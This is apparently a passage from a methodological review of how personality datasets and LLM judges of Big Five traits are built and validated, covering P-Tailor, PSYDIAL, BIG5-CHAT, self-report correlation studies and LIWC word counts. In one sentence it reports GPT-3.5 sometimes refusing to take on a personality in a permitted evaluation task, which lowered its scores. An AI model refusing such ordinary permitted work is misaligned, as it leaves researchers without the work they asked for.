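Dan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *P-Tailor* (later retitled *P-React*), used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at every stage of building their dataset. They started with student essays labelled with the writers' Big Five traits, and had GPT-3.5 pick out sentences that showed the labelled trait. GPT-3.5 then turned these sentences into conversations between a questioner and a character with the trait. Finally, the researchers had GPT-3.5 classify the character's personality in each conversation and discarded the conversations where the result didn't match the labelled trait, which left about 10,400.

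Starting from human essays did little to reduce the circularity, because GPT-3.5 chose which sentences to keep. Its instructions for conscientiousness, for example, listed six aspects of the trait, including orderliness and self-discipline, so it was unlikely to keep a conscientious student's remarks about anything else.

The dialogues also differ in turn length, which has little to do with most of the traits. Those for high levels of a trait average 28 words per turn, compared with 13 for low levels. For extraversion, the figures are 40 and 12. A model trained on this dataset could learn to separate high from low levels largely by length.

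Dan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on the dialogues, asked it interview questions about its personality and had GPT-3.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 4.94 when it was supposed to be high in a trait and 1.23 when it was supposed to be low. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.48 and 2.87 when given persona prompts, partly because it sometimes refused to take on a personality. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models could make their measurements less accurate, and suggest that they may have underestimated the trained model's performance. If the training data and the judge shared a stereotype, however, the scores would overstate that performance.

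*PSYDIAL* (Han, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for each stage of a similar pipeline. ChatGPT wrote Korean conversations between two friends, each either extraverted or introverted. In early trials it tended to write about extraverts going to parties and introverts reading. To get more variety, the researchers gave it short profiles of people from an existing dataset and had it choose a sentence that fitted the assigned trait. It often chose "I love to dance" for extraverts and "I love to read" for introverts. In 1,051 of 4,000 cases it chose nothing and wrote that details such as a person's job or family don't directly indicate extraversion. The pipeline dropped these cases, so selection began before ChatGPT wrote any dialogue.

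Of the other 2,949 dialogues, ChatGPT rejected 208 because the speakers didn't show the assigned personalities, and one for its style. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the 208 up to three times, and 188 passed. Some of the rejections were probably errors, because ChatGPT tended to compare the two speakers. When both were extraverts, it often labelled the slightly quieter one an introvert.

The personality check rejected only 7 percent of the dialogues at first, so it can't have changed the dataset as much as the filter in the invented example. ChatGPT's choice of profile sentences and the way it wrote probably mattered more. Because ChatGPT both wrote and checked the dialogues, the high pass rate could mean that they were good or that it applied the same criteria for an extravert in both steps.

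Han and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the pipeline worked. After filtering, the extraverts' and introverts' lines overlapped less on a map of their meanings, but discarding subtle dialogues would have the same effect. Small Korean models trained on the dataset also produced replies with the right personality up to 88 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for models not trained on it. The classifier that judged these replies was also trained on PSYDIAL, so the result shows that the small models learned PSYDIAL's version of extraversion. The paper reports no human ratings of the dialogues.

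### A 2026 dataset with realistic test messages

The models in those studies are long out of date, but researchers still use models to filter generated text, as Geng et al. and Lu et al. did in the 2026 studies described earlier.

In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) were building a virtual patient that changes its manner in response to what the user writes. They needed a small, fast model to score messages for dominance and warmth. GPT-4.1 first described each level of the two traits on a scale from −5 to 5, then wrote 2,210 German sentences to match. Each sentence's label was the level it was written to express. The researchers noticed that this generated data was too clear.

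The researchers found that GPT-4.1 favoured sentences that plainly showed a trait, whereas real conversations are full of replies such as "Okay" and "No" that reveal very little. They therefore tested their models on 109 more realistic messages from patients and doctors, although they don't explain who wrote these. Three raters with a background in psychology scored the messages, and the researchers treated the median score as correct. The raters' agreement was 0.60 for dominance and 0.58 for warmth, where 1 is perfect.

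The small model was Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, which the researchers trained in two ways. The table shows how often some of the models matched the experts' score exactly, and how far off they were on average:

| Model | Dominance: exact match | Dominance: average error | Warmth: exact match | Warmth: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen, untrained | 2% | 3.0 | 4% | 4.0 |
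| Small Qwen, fine-tuned to write scores | 26% | 1.6 | 7% | 2.8 |
| Small Qwen with a new scoring layer | 23% | 2.2 | 16% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 1.1 | 20% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 2.8 | 32% | 1.1 |

The figures for the untrained Qwen and Llama are for a short prompt, and those for GPT-4.1 are for a longer one.

Training on generated sentences clearly helped with realistic messages, so such data has some use outside the loop of models writing and checking data. On dominance, the small models did much better than GPT-4.1, which had written their training data. GPT-4.1 may be better at writing a sentence with a given level of dominance than at rating one. On warmth, though, the small models did worse than GPT-4.1, and one of them matched the experts less often than the 9 percent expected from random guesses on an 11-point scale.

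With only 109 test messages, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 26 percent figure runs from about 18 to 35 percent, which is too wide to establish whether that model is really worse than Llama at exact matches on dominance. Pielage and colleagues chose the best version of each trained model by its results on held-out generated sentences, but they don't report those results, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the models lost when they moved to realistic messages.

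### Steering a model with human writing

Another partial remedy is to use human writing when generating the data. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected to prompts such as "You are the life of the party" because language models don't attend parties. The researchers instead trained small Llama 3 models on 846,304 Facebook posts with trait scores, and used these "expert" models to steer a larger Llama 3 model as it wrote.

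A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues added half of the expert's logit to the larger model's:

combined logit = larger model's logit + 0.5 × expert's logit

Suppose the larger model gives "party" and "book" a logit of 2 each, so that they are equally likely, and an expert trained on extraverts' posts gives them 3 and 1. The combined logits are 3.5 and 2.5, which makes "party" about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as "book".

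The researchers took 10,000 scenes from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For each scene, they kept one speaker's words and generated ten replies, one for the high and one for the low level of each Big Five trait, which produced 100,000 short exchanges. The situations therefore come from a language model, and the larger Llama model still influences every word of the replies. Some replies are quite stereotyped. In one example, a friend asks how the other speaker is feeling after a stressful moment, and the high-openness reply mentions a "creative rut" and an art project and calls the friend a "muse".

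It is also unclear how well the trait scores reflect the people who wrote the posts. Li and colleagues describe them as the writers' scores, but *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which they cite as the source of the posts, estimated scores from the text of each message. Vu and colleagues trained a program on people who had supplied both social media posts and personality scores, so that it learned which topics go with which traits. They then applied it to single messages, so a message about a party would get a high extraversion score whoever wrote it.

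*PsychAdapter* describes how blogs and tweets were labelled, but the Facebook posts may have been labelled differently. If the method was the same, that would explain why a classifier could tell high from low scores in single posts with 93.8 percent accuracy, since the classifier would be recovering scores that a program had calculated from the same words. Such labels still have an advantage over GPT-3.5's, because the links between topics and traits come from data on real people.

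*PsychAdapter* also shows how the choice of examples can make validation easy. Two psychologists with doctorates read sets of five generated messages and judged whether each set was meant to be low, neutral or high in a trait. They were right 87 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing, and their agreement was 0.76 across this test and a similar one. But the high and low sets represented people three standard deviations from the average, and in a bell curve only about one person in 740 scores that high. One high-extraversion message read, "i like to party and drink with my friends". Across both tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right slightly more often than the psychologists (93.5 against 89.2 percent), and Vu and colleagues used it as the rater for most of their later experiments.

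For BIG5-CHAT, two graduate students compared 200 steered replies with ones that the larger Llama model had written from a simple trait prompt. The students judged that the steered replies expressed the trait better in 50 percent of comparisons and worse in 10 percent, with the rest tied. Replies do well on this measure by displaying the trait strongly, so the students' judgments of realism are better evidence that the human posts helped. They found the steered replies more realistic in 48 percent of comparisons and less realistic in 10 percent.

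### Building dialogues from journals

Pal, Das and Srihari (2024), in *Beyond Discrete Personas*, gave the model more human writing to work from. They collected 18,817 journal entries from Reddit and had Llama 3 70B use them to write 418,476 conversations between pairs of the journals' authors.

The researchers used a classifier trained on PANDORA, a dataset about the personalities of Reddit users, to estimate the traits shown in each journal entry. They then removed entries that differed too much from the author's usual profile, and authors who differed too much from the average author. Unlike the other filters, which favour the clearest displays of a trait, this one favours typical people and could remove the most distinctive ones. The version of the dataset that gave the best personality results used the stricter of the two limits they tested for authors.

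Human sources are also biased. People often write about bad experiences in their journals, so the dataset contains too much neuroticism. When Pal and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on all the dialogues, its neuroticism score on a separate test rose from 0.52 to 0.65 (out of 1) and its extraversion score fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

### Who validated the datasets

The five datasets differ greatly in how much people checked them:

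| Study | Writer of the text | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | None reported | Not applicable |
| Han and colleagues | ChatGPT | None reported | Not applicable |
| Pielage and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Three experts rated 109 separate test messages | 0.60 for dominance, 0.58 for warmth |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3, steered by models trained on posts | Two graduate students compared 200 pairs of replies | 0.50 for trait expression, 0.55 for realism |
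| Pal and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, using Reddit journals | People and GPT-4o rated dialogues | Described as strong between people and GPT-4o |

The agreement figures use different statistics, so they aren't directly comparable. None of these checks had people read the dialogues that a filter had rejected. With little effort, a researcher could mix a few hundred rejected and accepted dialogues, hide the labels and ask people which trait each dialogue shows. The results would give the two pass rates in the invented example.

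### Whether the training carries over to human writing

A classifier that has learned only a stereotype should do well on generated text and badly on text by people. Few of these studies test for this. The closest to such a test is the evaluation of the trained Qwen models on realistic messages, which gave mixed results. Alsadhan's emotion classifiers, described earlier, did much worse when moved between generated and human text.

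Li and colleagues also tried their method on student essays with self-reported traits. A classifier trained only on the essays was right 50 to 60 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and adding the Facebook posts to its training data didn't help. They concluded that the essays were unsuitable because they are long and reflective, whereas the posts are short and casual. The essay labels may also be part of the problem, since they come from questionnaires, which can record traits that don't show in a person's writing. Since even a classifier trained on the essays did poorly, the experiment doesn't show that the classifier learned a stereotype from the posts. But it does mean that the 93.8 percent accuracy on posts doesn't indicate how well a classifier can identify self-reported traits.

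## Testing judges on human writing with self-reported traits

To test whether a judge can recognise traits in human writing, researchers give it text by people who have filled in a personality questionnaire. The judge scores the text without seeing the answers, and the researchers correlate its scores with the questionnaire scores. The questionnaire is an outside anchor, meaning evidence about a trait that does not come from a language model's judgment. If the judge scored extraversion using features unrelated to how extraverts write, the correlation would be close to zero.

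### What self-reports can anchor

A clearly positive correlation shows that some of the signs the judge relies on go with the trait as people see it in themselves. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* points out that self-reports depend heavily on self-insight. The same person also writes the text and answers the questionnaire. Suppose Tom considers himself organised, although his reports are always late. He may describe his careful plans in a diary and also agree strongly that he "does a thorough job". A judge that rates him as organised based on the diary will match his questionnaire, but both will be wrong about how he works.

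Questionnaires can also make a judge look worse than it is. Several of these studies use ten-item questionnaires, with only two items per trait. Scales this short contain a lot of random error, which lowers the correlation just as noise in human ratings does. If a scale's reliability is 0.49, even a judge that tracked the error-free scores perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.70, the square root of 0.49.

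### Encouraging results from posts and diaries

Peters and Matz (2023) ran an early test in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 200 most recent Facebook updates from each of 1,000 adults. The models' scores correlated modestly with the adults' self-reported scores, at 0.29 on average, which is about 8 percent of the variation. Programs trained specifically to predict personality from social media text had averaged about 0.37 in earlier research. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites similar correlations, about 0.25 to 0.40, for ChatGPT-4 on other written text.

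The Facebook study also found signs of gender stereotyping. Both models rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, but the self-reports showed no such differences. Women described themselves as more neurotic than men did, which the models missed. Peters and Matz note that women may reveal more about themselves online, so biased training data isn't the only possible cause.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models score the Big Five from recordings of people saying whatever came to mind and from daily video diaries. None of the models had special training for the task ("zero-shot"). Agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-reports and ratings by people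 who know the person. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

That prediction is stronger evidence than the agreement with questionnaires, because it connects the judge's scores to something beyond a person's general self-description. But the comparison with friends and family is indirect, because the benchmark comes from other research on other people. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, which describes the study of just over 160 people, says the researchers did not test the models against ratings by the participants' own friends or relatives.

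*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up on the 108 people who kept diaries. Each day, participants talked for about a minute about the day's most significant event. Six models then scored the entries for five kinds of psychological problem, such as detachment from others and lack of self-control. The correlation between the models' average scores and people's own daily ratings was 0.42 when comparing different people and 0.28 when comparing one person's good and bad days.

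The diary and the daily ratings covered the same days, so a bad fortnight would show up in both. However, trainee clinical psychologists had interviewed the participants before the diaries began. All five of the models' scores were related to problems the interviewers had identified, so the scores did not merely reflect the participants' mood during the diary period. Those problems were clinical, though, so the results may not hold for ordinary differences in the Big Five.

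### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Results from interviews are much less encouraging. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on 555 interviews with American adults about their previous day, a difficult situation and other recent experiences. The researchers could use 518 of them, each paired with a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Four models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, scored the transcripts.

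The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and the highest for a single questionnaire item was 0.27. For extraversion, the four models' correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.04. When the researchers sorted trait scores into low, moderate and high, agreement with the questionnaires never exceeded 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judges were nevertheless very consistent. When GPT-4.1 mini scored 50 transcripts three times, the reliability of its trait scores was between 0.81 and 1.00. Agreement among three models from different developers ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. A researcher without the questionnaires could easily have taken these figures as evidence that the scores were accurate.

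An example in *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how a plausible judgment can differ from a self-report. GPT-5 mini gave a student 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, citing her talkativeness, her many friends, and the dancing and dinners of a sorority's recruitment week. Her self-reported score was 2.0. The model gave the high score even though its response included a caveat that recruitment week had probably shaped her behaviour. Two questionnaire items could have understated how sociable she is, but the signs the model cited are also textbook signs of extraversion.

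Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each scored two years of Facebook activity by 1,214 Italians ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The first three columns of figures below come from the study. The last corrects for questionnaire error by dividing the agreement with self-report by the square root of the reliability:

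| Trait | Agreement between models | Models and self-report | Questionnaire reliability | Models and self-report, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Openness | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The corrected figures are probably too high, because the usual estimate of reliability tends to be too low for two-item scales that cover a broad trait. Even so, each is well below the agreement between the models.

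The data can't show whether the gap reflects a stereotype the two models share, because it could also arise from both models reading the same posts. A cheerful Facebook page looks cheerful to any competent reader, even if its owner dislikes socializing.

### Why the correlations differ

The four studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Text per person | Questionnaire | Correlations with self-report |
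|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates, about 3,400 words | 100 items | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook activity, about 94 entries | 10 items | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview, about 3,000 words | 10 items | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | About 15 diaries, 1,800 words in all | 81 items, daily | 0.32 to 0.61 |

How many days the text covers may matter more than how much text there is. Someone who complains in a single interview may be having a bad week, but someone who complains in 15 diaries probably complains a lot. The amount of text doesn't explain the differences, since the diaries were shorter than the interviews. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, an earlier version of the interview study, 100 words were too few for most traits, but the whole transcript gave no better correlations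 than the first 1,000 words.

The questions people answer also affect what a judge can see of their personality. The diary writers had to describe how they had behaved and felt during an event they chose. The interviewers asked many participants about hardships such as a serious illness, which an extravert and an introvert may describe in similar ways. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) found that questions written to bring out a particular trait produced more relevant material and more accurate scores than general questions did.

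Ringwald and colleagues told the models to answer as if they were the participant and listed signs of each problem to look for. The interview prompt contained only a request for five scores and did not define the traits. A second version added an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy hardly changed, and agreement between the models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34.

Zhu and colleagues also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts. This can reverse a sentence's meaning, because the standard list of common words in the software they used includes "not", so "I do not like parties" could reach the judge as "like parties". But in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) later gave GPT-5 mini the conversations in their original form, and its best correlation was only 0.16, so the main problem must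 lie elsewhere.

Differences between the models could explain some of the gap. The diary study averaged across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the interview study used smaller ones and reported each separately. But averaging didn't produce high correlations for the Italian Facebook users. Chance also contributes, since a correlation of 0.42 among 108 people has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.56.

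*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews other studies, which found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 for Chinese counselling conversations but mostly null or negative correlations elsewhere. Several of these studies don't report text length or the distribution of trait scores, so readers can't tell why the results differ.

### The choice of statistic

The same scores can look excellent or useless depending on the statistic. Suppose three people rate their own agreeableness at 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the judge's scores are in the same order as the self-ratings and, like them, evenly spaced. But the judge's scores are 1.5 points too high on average. If 3.5 or more counts as high, the judge calls all three people high, and it agrees with the categories from their self-ratings no more often than expected by chance.

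Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, studied 374 people at workplace training sessions in China, who looked at a picture and said aloud which characters they resembled, liked and disliked. When a language model scored these answers directly, its scores partly preserved how people ranked on the questionnaire, especially for extraversion. But the scores were further from the questionnaire results than if the model had given everyone the average. It overestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness in people who were low in them, and underestimated neuroticism and openness in people who were high in them.

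Judges don't always err in the same direction. ChatGPT made 155 Czech speakers look better on every trait when it scored their short texts, and the models in the interview study rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious. But on Facebook posts, both GPT models in the 2023 study and both models in the Italian study underestimated those two traits. Differences between the participants may partly explain this. The people in the interview study rated their own agreeableness at only 2.6 out of 5 on average, while the Chinese participants rated theirs at about 3.6 on the same scale. Because the direction of the error varies, a researcher can't correct for a judge's bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

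### Judges trained on people's own answers

Researchers can fine-tune a judge, or train it further, on texts paired with questionnaire scores instead of relying on what it already associates with a trait. Chawota and colleagues compared several ways of scoring people's written answers. All showed some validity, but fine-tuned models did best and zero-shot scoring did worst. In *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews*, a small fine-tuned model reached correlations above 0.40 on interviews with 1,409 older adults.

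Fine-tuning reduces the circularity because the model can learn which signs in a text correlate with the writer's questionnaire answers, even if no textbook mentions them. But the result depends on what the model learns to predict. When Chawota and colleagues trained models on ratings of the written answers, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.83 with those ratings. That shows how well a model can learn to judge the traits a text displays, which is easier than predicting how the writer would fill in a questionnaire.

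Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study reports the largest improvement. After fine-tuning on 80 percent of the interviews, GPT-4.1 mini predicted conscientiousness in the rest at 0.72 and agreeableness at 0.63. Openness remained slightly negative, and extraversion was 0.39 in one training run and 0.17 in another with the same settings.

The figure for conscientiousness is surprisingly close to the limit set by the questionnaire, whose reliability for that trait was 0.69. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.83. One possible reason for the high figure is that the interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the questions often revealed which group a person was in. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students, for example, a model could do well by recognising firefighters.

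Results from a simpler program in the same study hint that this happened. It predicted conscientiousness at 0.58 after training on only 82 people and at 0.48 after training on 414. A program should need less data to recognise a few groups than to learn subtle signs of a trait. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the program's fixed settings may explain the pattern. Testing the models within each group would help settle the question.

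### Training models to write like people with a given profile

If human writing contains clear signs of personality, a model trained on it might acquire the writers' traits. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, using 2,467 student essays labelled high or low on each of the Big Five. They fine-tuned five models, the largest being GPT-3.5, and tried to induce each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. The models then wrote an essay and answered a personality questionnaire, so no judge was involved.

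Training made the answers more stable but not more accurate. No model matched more than 3 of the 32 profiles, and guessing would match 1 on average. Gemma 7B matched 3 before any training and no more than 2 afterwards.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that essays on no particular subject lack the cues needed to convey a personality. This fits what the BIG5-CHAT researchers found earlier, that classifiers trained on student essays did barely better than guessing. But small, old models and a limited form of fine-tuning could also have caused the failure. Or the models may have learned to write like the students without applying this to a questionnaire.

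Matching a whole profile is also a strict test. A model that gets each trait right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), or in two or three of 32 cases. The poor result for whole profiles may therefore reflect only the weak accuracy on single traits.

A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also predicted traits from the essays, and one of its mistakes resembles the sorority student's case. The model rated a writer who "had a blast" on a night out as extraverted, but the writer's questionnaire answers indicated introversion. Much of the essay was about living at home and not being able to go out freely. Rajput and colleagues think the model gave too much weight to the writer's wish for fun and too little to how the writer lived.

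### From people's text to models' text

Researchers sometimes justify using a judge on model text by citing its success on human text. For example, Nagao and colleagues cite Wright and colleagues to support having Gemini score GPT-5.2's conversations.

The citation doesn't support even their limited claim to estimate how personality comes across to people. Wright and colleagues compared models' scores with people's self-reports, not with how observers perceived those people. A judge could predict self-reports well and still differ from human readers, for instance by detecting an anxious turn of phrase that most readers would miss.

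Even if a judge measures traits accurately in people, we can conclude that it does so in models only by assuming that the same words are evidence of the same trait whoever wrote them. Suppose 60 percent of agreeable people and 30 percent of disagreeable people thank the other person in a tense conversation. Agreeable people are then twice as likely to give thanks, so a judge is right to count thanks as evidence of agreeableness. But if chat models' replies include thanks in 98 percent of such conversations, however the models behave elsewhere, a judge can't use thanks to tell which model is more agreeable.

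Persona conditioning makes this worse. People mention parties in their diaries because they went to some or wanted to, but a target model may mention them only because its prompt asks for an outgoing character.

Models also write differently from people even when continuing a person's text. In *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025) gave two small open models the first half of people's stream-of-consciousness essays and had them write the rest, sometimes with the writer's Big Five traits as a guide. The results consistently bore little resemblance to human writing. Streams of thought were one of the two kinds of text on which Wright and colleagues' judges did well, so that success may not carry over to streams of thought written by models.

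Correlations also depend on how much the writers differ from one another. Let r be the correlation between a judge's scores and a trait in one group. In a second group, the trait's standard deviation is u times as large, but the judge responds to the trait in the same way and makes errors of the same size. The new correlation is:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Starting from a correlation of 0.40 in people, this gives:

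| How much the trait varies in the second group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much as in people | 0.11 |
| As much as in people | 0.40 |
| Three times as much as in people | 0.79 |

Default assistants from different companies may resemble the first row, since post-training has made them similarly calm and helpful. If persona prompts produced extreme traits, a set of personas would resemble the last row. But prompts may exaggerate only how the traits are displayed, in which case the judge's scores would spread out without predicting behaviour better. A correlation from human text therefore can't be used to estimate a judge's accuracy on model text, or even to set a lower limit on it.

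The judge's baseline may not transfer from people to models either. The judge's bias already changes direction between people's Facebook posts and interviews, so there is little reason to expect it to stay the same for an assistant's text. An agreeableness score of 4 could be somewhat above average for a person but ordinary for a chatbot.

To support applying results from human writing to models, researchers would have to test one judge on texts that people and models wrote for the same task and at the same length, using the same scoring prompt. Both groups would need a measure of personality that doesn't depend on the judge. For the models, this would have to be behaviour, because their self-reports often don't match what they do. The texts should include both subtle and obvious displays of each trait, since a judge may be accurate on one kind and not the other.

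If the judge's scores mean the same thing for people and models, they should predict the same behaviour in both. Suppose people who score 4 for extraversion start a conversation with a stranger in six out of ten opportunities, and models with the same score do so in two out of ten. The judge might still rank correctly within each group, but a 4 would mean something different for people than for models.

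## Word-based text analysis as an outside check

Psychologists were studying personality by counting words long before language models could judge it. Word counts are crude, but their categories come from human judges or data on people, not from what a language model has learned about extraverts, so the counts can serve as at least a partial outside check.

### Counting words in fixed categories

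In closed-vocabulary analysis, the researcher decides in advance which words to count. The most widely used tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Human judges sorted common words into its categories, which include pronouns, articles, family and emotions. The 2007 version had 64 categories, according to *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013). For most categories, a text's score is the share of its words that belong to the category.

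Take an invented sentence of 20 words: "I love meeting new people, and we had such a great time with our friends at the party last night." With a simplified dictionary, the count might look like this:

| Category | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | love, great | 10% |
| Pronouns | I, we, our | 15% |
| Social words | people, friends, party | 15% |
| Negative emotion | none | 0% |

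To infer extraversion from these percentages, a researcher has to know how each category correlates with extraversion in people, and those correlations are weak. Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, combined 31 samples with a total of 85,724 people. The strongest correlations between LIWC categories and self-reported traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.14. Together, the 52 categories they analyzed explained about 5 percent of the variation in a trait, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23.

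Observers' ratings followed the words much more closely than self-reports did. The strongest correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, and the categories explained 38.5 percent of the variation. Only 20 of the 260 combinations of trait and category correlated with both kinds of rating. In the supplement, Koutsoumpis and colleagues call the correlations with self-reports "cue validity" and those with observers' ratings "cue utilization". Observers may see things that people don't admit about themselves. But part of the gap could come from observers' beliefs about how an agreeable person talks, for example, and a language model could have learned the same beliefs.

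### Letting the data choose the words

Open-vocabulary analysis starts without categories. Schwartz and colleagues collected 15.4 million Facebook messages from about 75,000 volunteers who had taken personality tests, and analysed them in three steps:

- A program extracted words, phrases of up to three words, and topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together.
- For each of these, the researchers calculated how strongly its use went with each trait, adjusting for age and gender.
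- They kept only the links that passed a very strict test of significance.

Some of the results match textbook descriptions of the traits. For example, neurotic people used "sick of" and "depressed" unusually often. Other results are harder to guess from a trait's definition. Introverts mentioned anime, manga and Pokémon more, and emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, snowboarding, church and meetings more.

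Researchers can turn such links into a predictor. The simplest kind gives each word or topic a weight and adds up the weighted frequencies. Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, built a predictor from the posts and questionnaire scores of 66,732 Facebook users. Neither kind of analysis needs a neural language model, unlike the embedding-based scoring described earlier.

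### Using word counts to check a persona

The simplest check is whether a persona changes how often a model uses the words that correlate with the trait in people. Li and colleagues, who built the BIG5-CHAT dataset, found that its agreeable, extraverted and conscientious replies contained more positive-emotion words and its neurotic replies fewer. They took the match with research on people as evidence of validity. However, a model that only imitated stereotypes would probably pass too, because people also expect an agreeable person to use more positive-emotion words.

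The size of the difference in word use is more informative. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) had personas chat, argue over a refund, agree on which artworks to save from a fire, and comfort someone. In the chat, positive-emotion words made up 10.3 percent of the highly agreeable personas' text and 4.6 percent of the disagreeable personas' text.

A rough calculation suggests that this gap of 5.7 percentage points is wider than self-reported agreeableness would predict. Suppose the two personas represent people two standard deviations above and below average in agreeableness, so that they are four apart. With a correlation of 0.14, the highest for self-reports, their use of positive-emotion words should differ by 0.56 standard deviations (4 × 0.14). The gap would match that only if one standard deviation were about 10 points, roughly as much as the agreeable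 personas' whole average. With 0.39, the highest correlation for observers, one standard deviation would have to be only 3.7 points, which is more plausible. The personas may therefore talk more like an observer's idea of agreeable and disagreeable people than like the people themselves.

Han and colleagues also scored the dialogues with a trained classifier and a language model judge, and the scores from all three methods broadly matched the prompted traits. In the word counts, the "high neuroticism" personas used fewer negative words than the "low" ones, probably because the researchers scored the trait in reverse, as emotional stability. The agreeable personas used almost exactly the same share of positive-emotion words in all four tasks, even in the refund dispute. The judge, however, which was told the task, generally found smaller differences between high and low personas in the dispute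 and the comforting task. Either the personas hardly adapted their vocabulary to the situation, or the judge detected changes that the word counts missed.

Word counts can also show how distinct personas are. In *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), a simple program used LIWC counts alone to tell "creative" personas from "analytical" ones with 98.5 percent accuracy. These personas aren't single Big Five traits, but such high accuracy would be surprising in people, because LIWC counts explain little of their traits.

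### Scoring model-written Facebook posts

Serapio-García and colleagues ran a larger test with a predictor trained on human data. They wrote 2,250 descriptions of invented people, each setting one Big Five trait at one of nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. Four models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) played each person, filling in a personality questionnaire and, separately, writing Facebook status updates.

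The predictor, Apply Magic Sauce, then estimated the traits shown in the updates. Its developers had trained it on people's status updates from a research dataset that was never public, so the language models are unlikely to have learned from the same data.

The predictor's estimates correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average. The researchers compared this with an average of 0.38 for people. The estimates also correlated with the trait level set in the prompt, with averages ranging from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

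The comparison with people is indirect. The 0.38 comes from earlier research, probably the study by Park and colleagues, not from running Apply Magic Sauce on comparable posts by people. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the tool's own agreement with people's questionnaires only as moderate.

Even if the tool would also reach 0.38 on people, the higher figure for models doesn't show that they express personality more faithfully. The same list of adjectives produced the questionnaire answers and the posts. For GPT-4o, the prompted level of extraversion correlated at 0.98 with the questionnaire score and at 0.83 with the post score. The path model would therefore predict a correlation of about 0.81 (0.98 × 0.83) between questionnaire and posts across the extraversion prompts, even if GPT-4o had no lasting tendency.

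A wider range of trait scores may also have raised the correlation. By the formula in the previous section, a predictor that reaches 0.38 in ordinary people would reach 0.67 in a group whose traits varied 2.2 times as much. Prompts containing "extremely" produce a wide range, with GPT-4o's typical extraversion score running from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest. But only 450 of the 2,250 prompts targeted any one trait, so each trait varied less across the full set, and range may explain only part of the difference.

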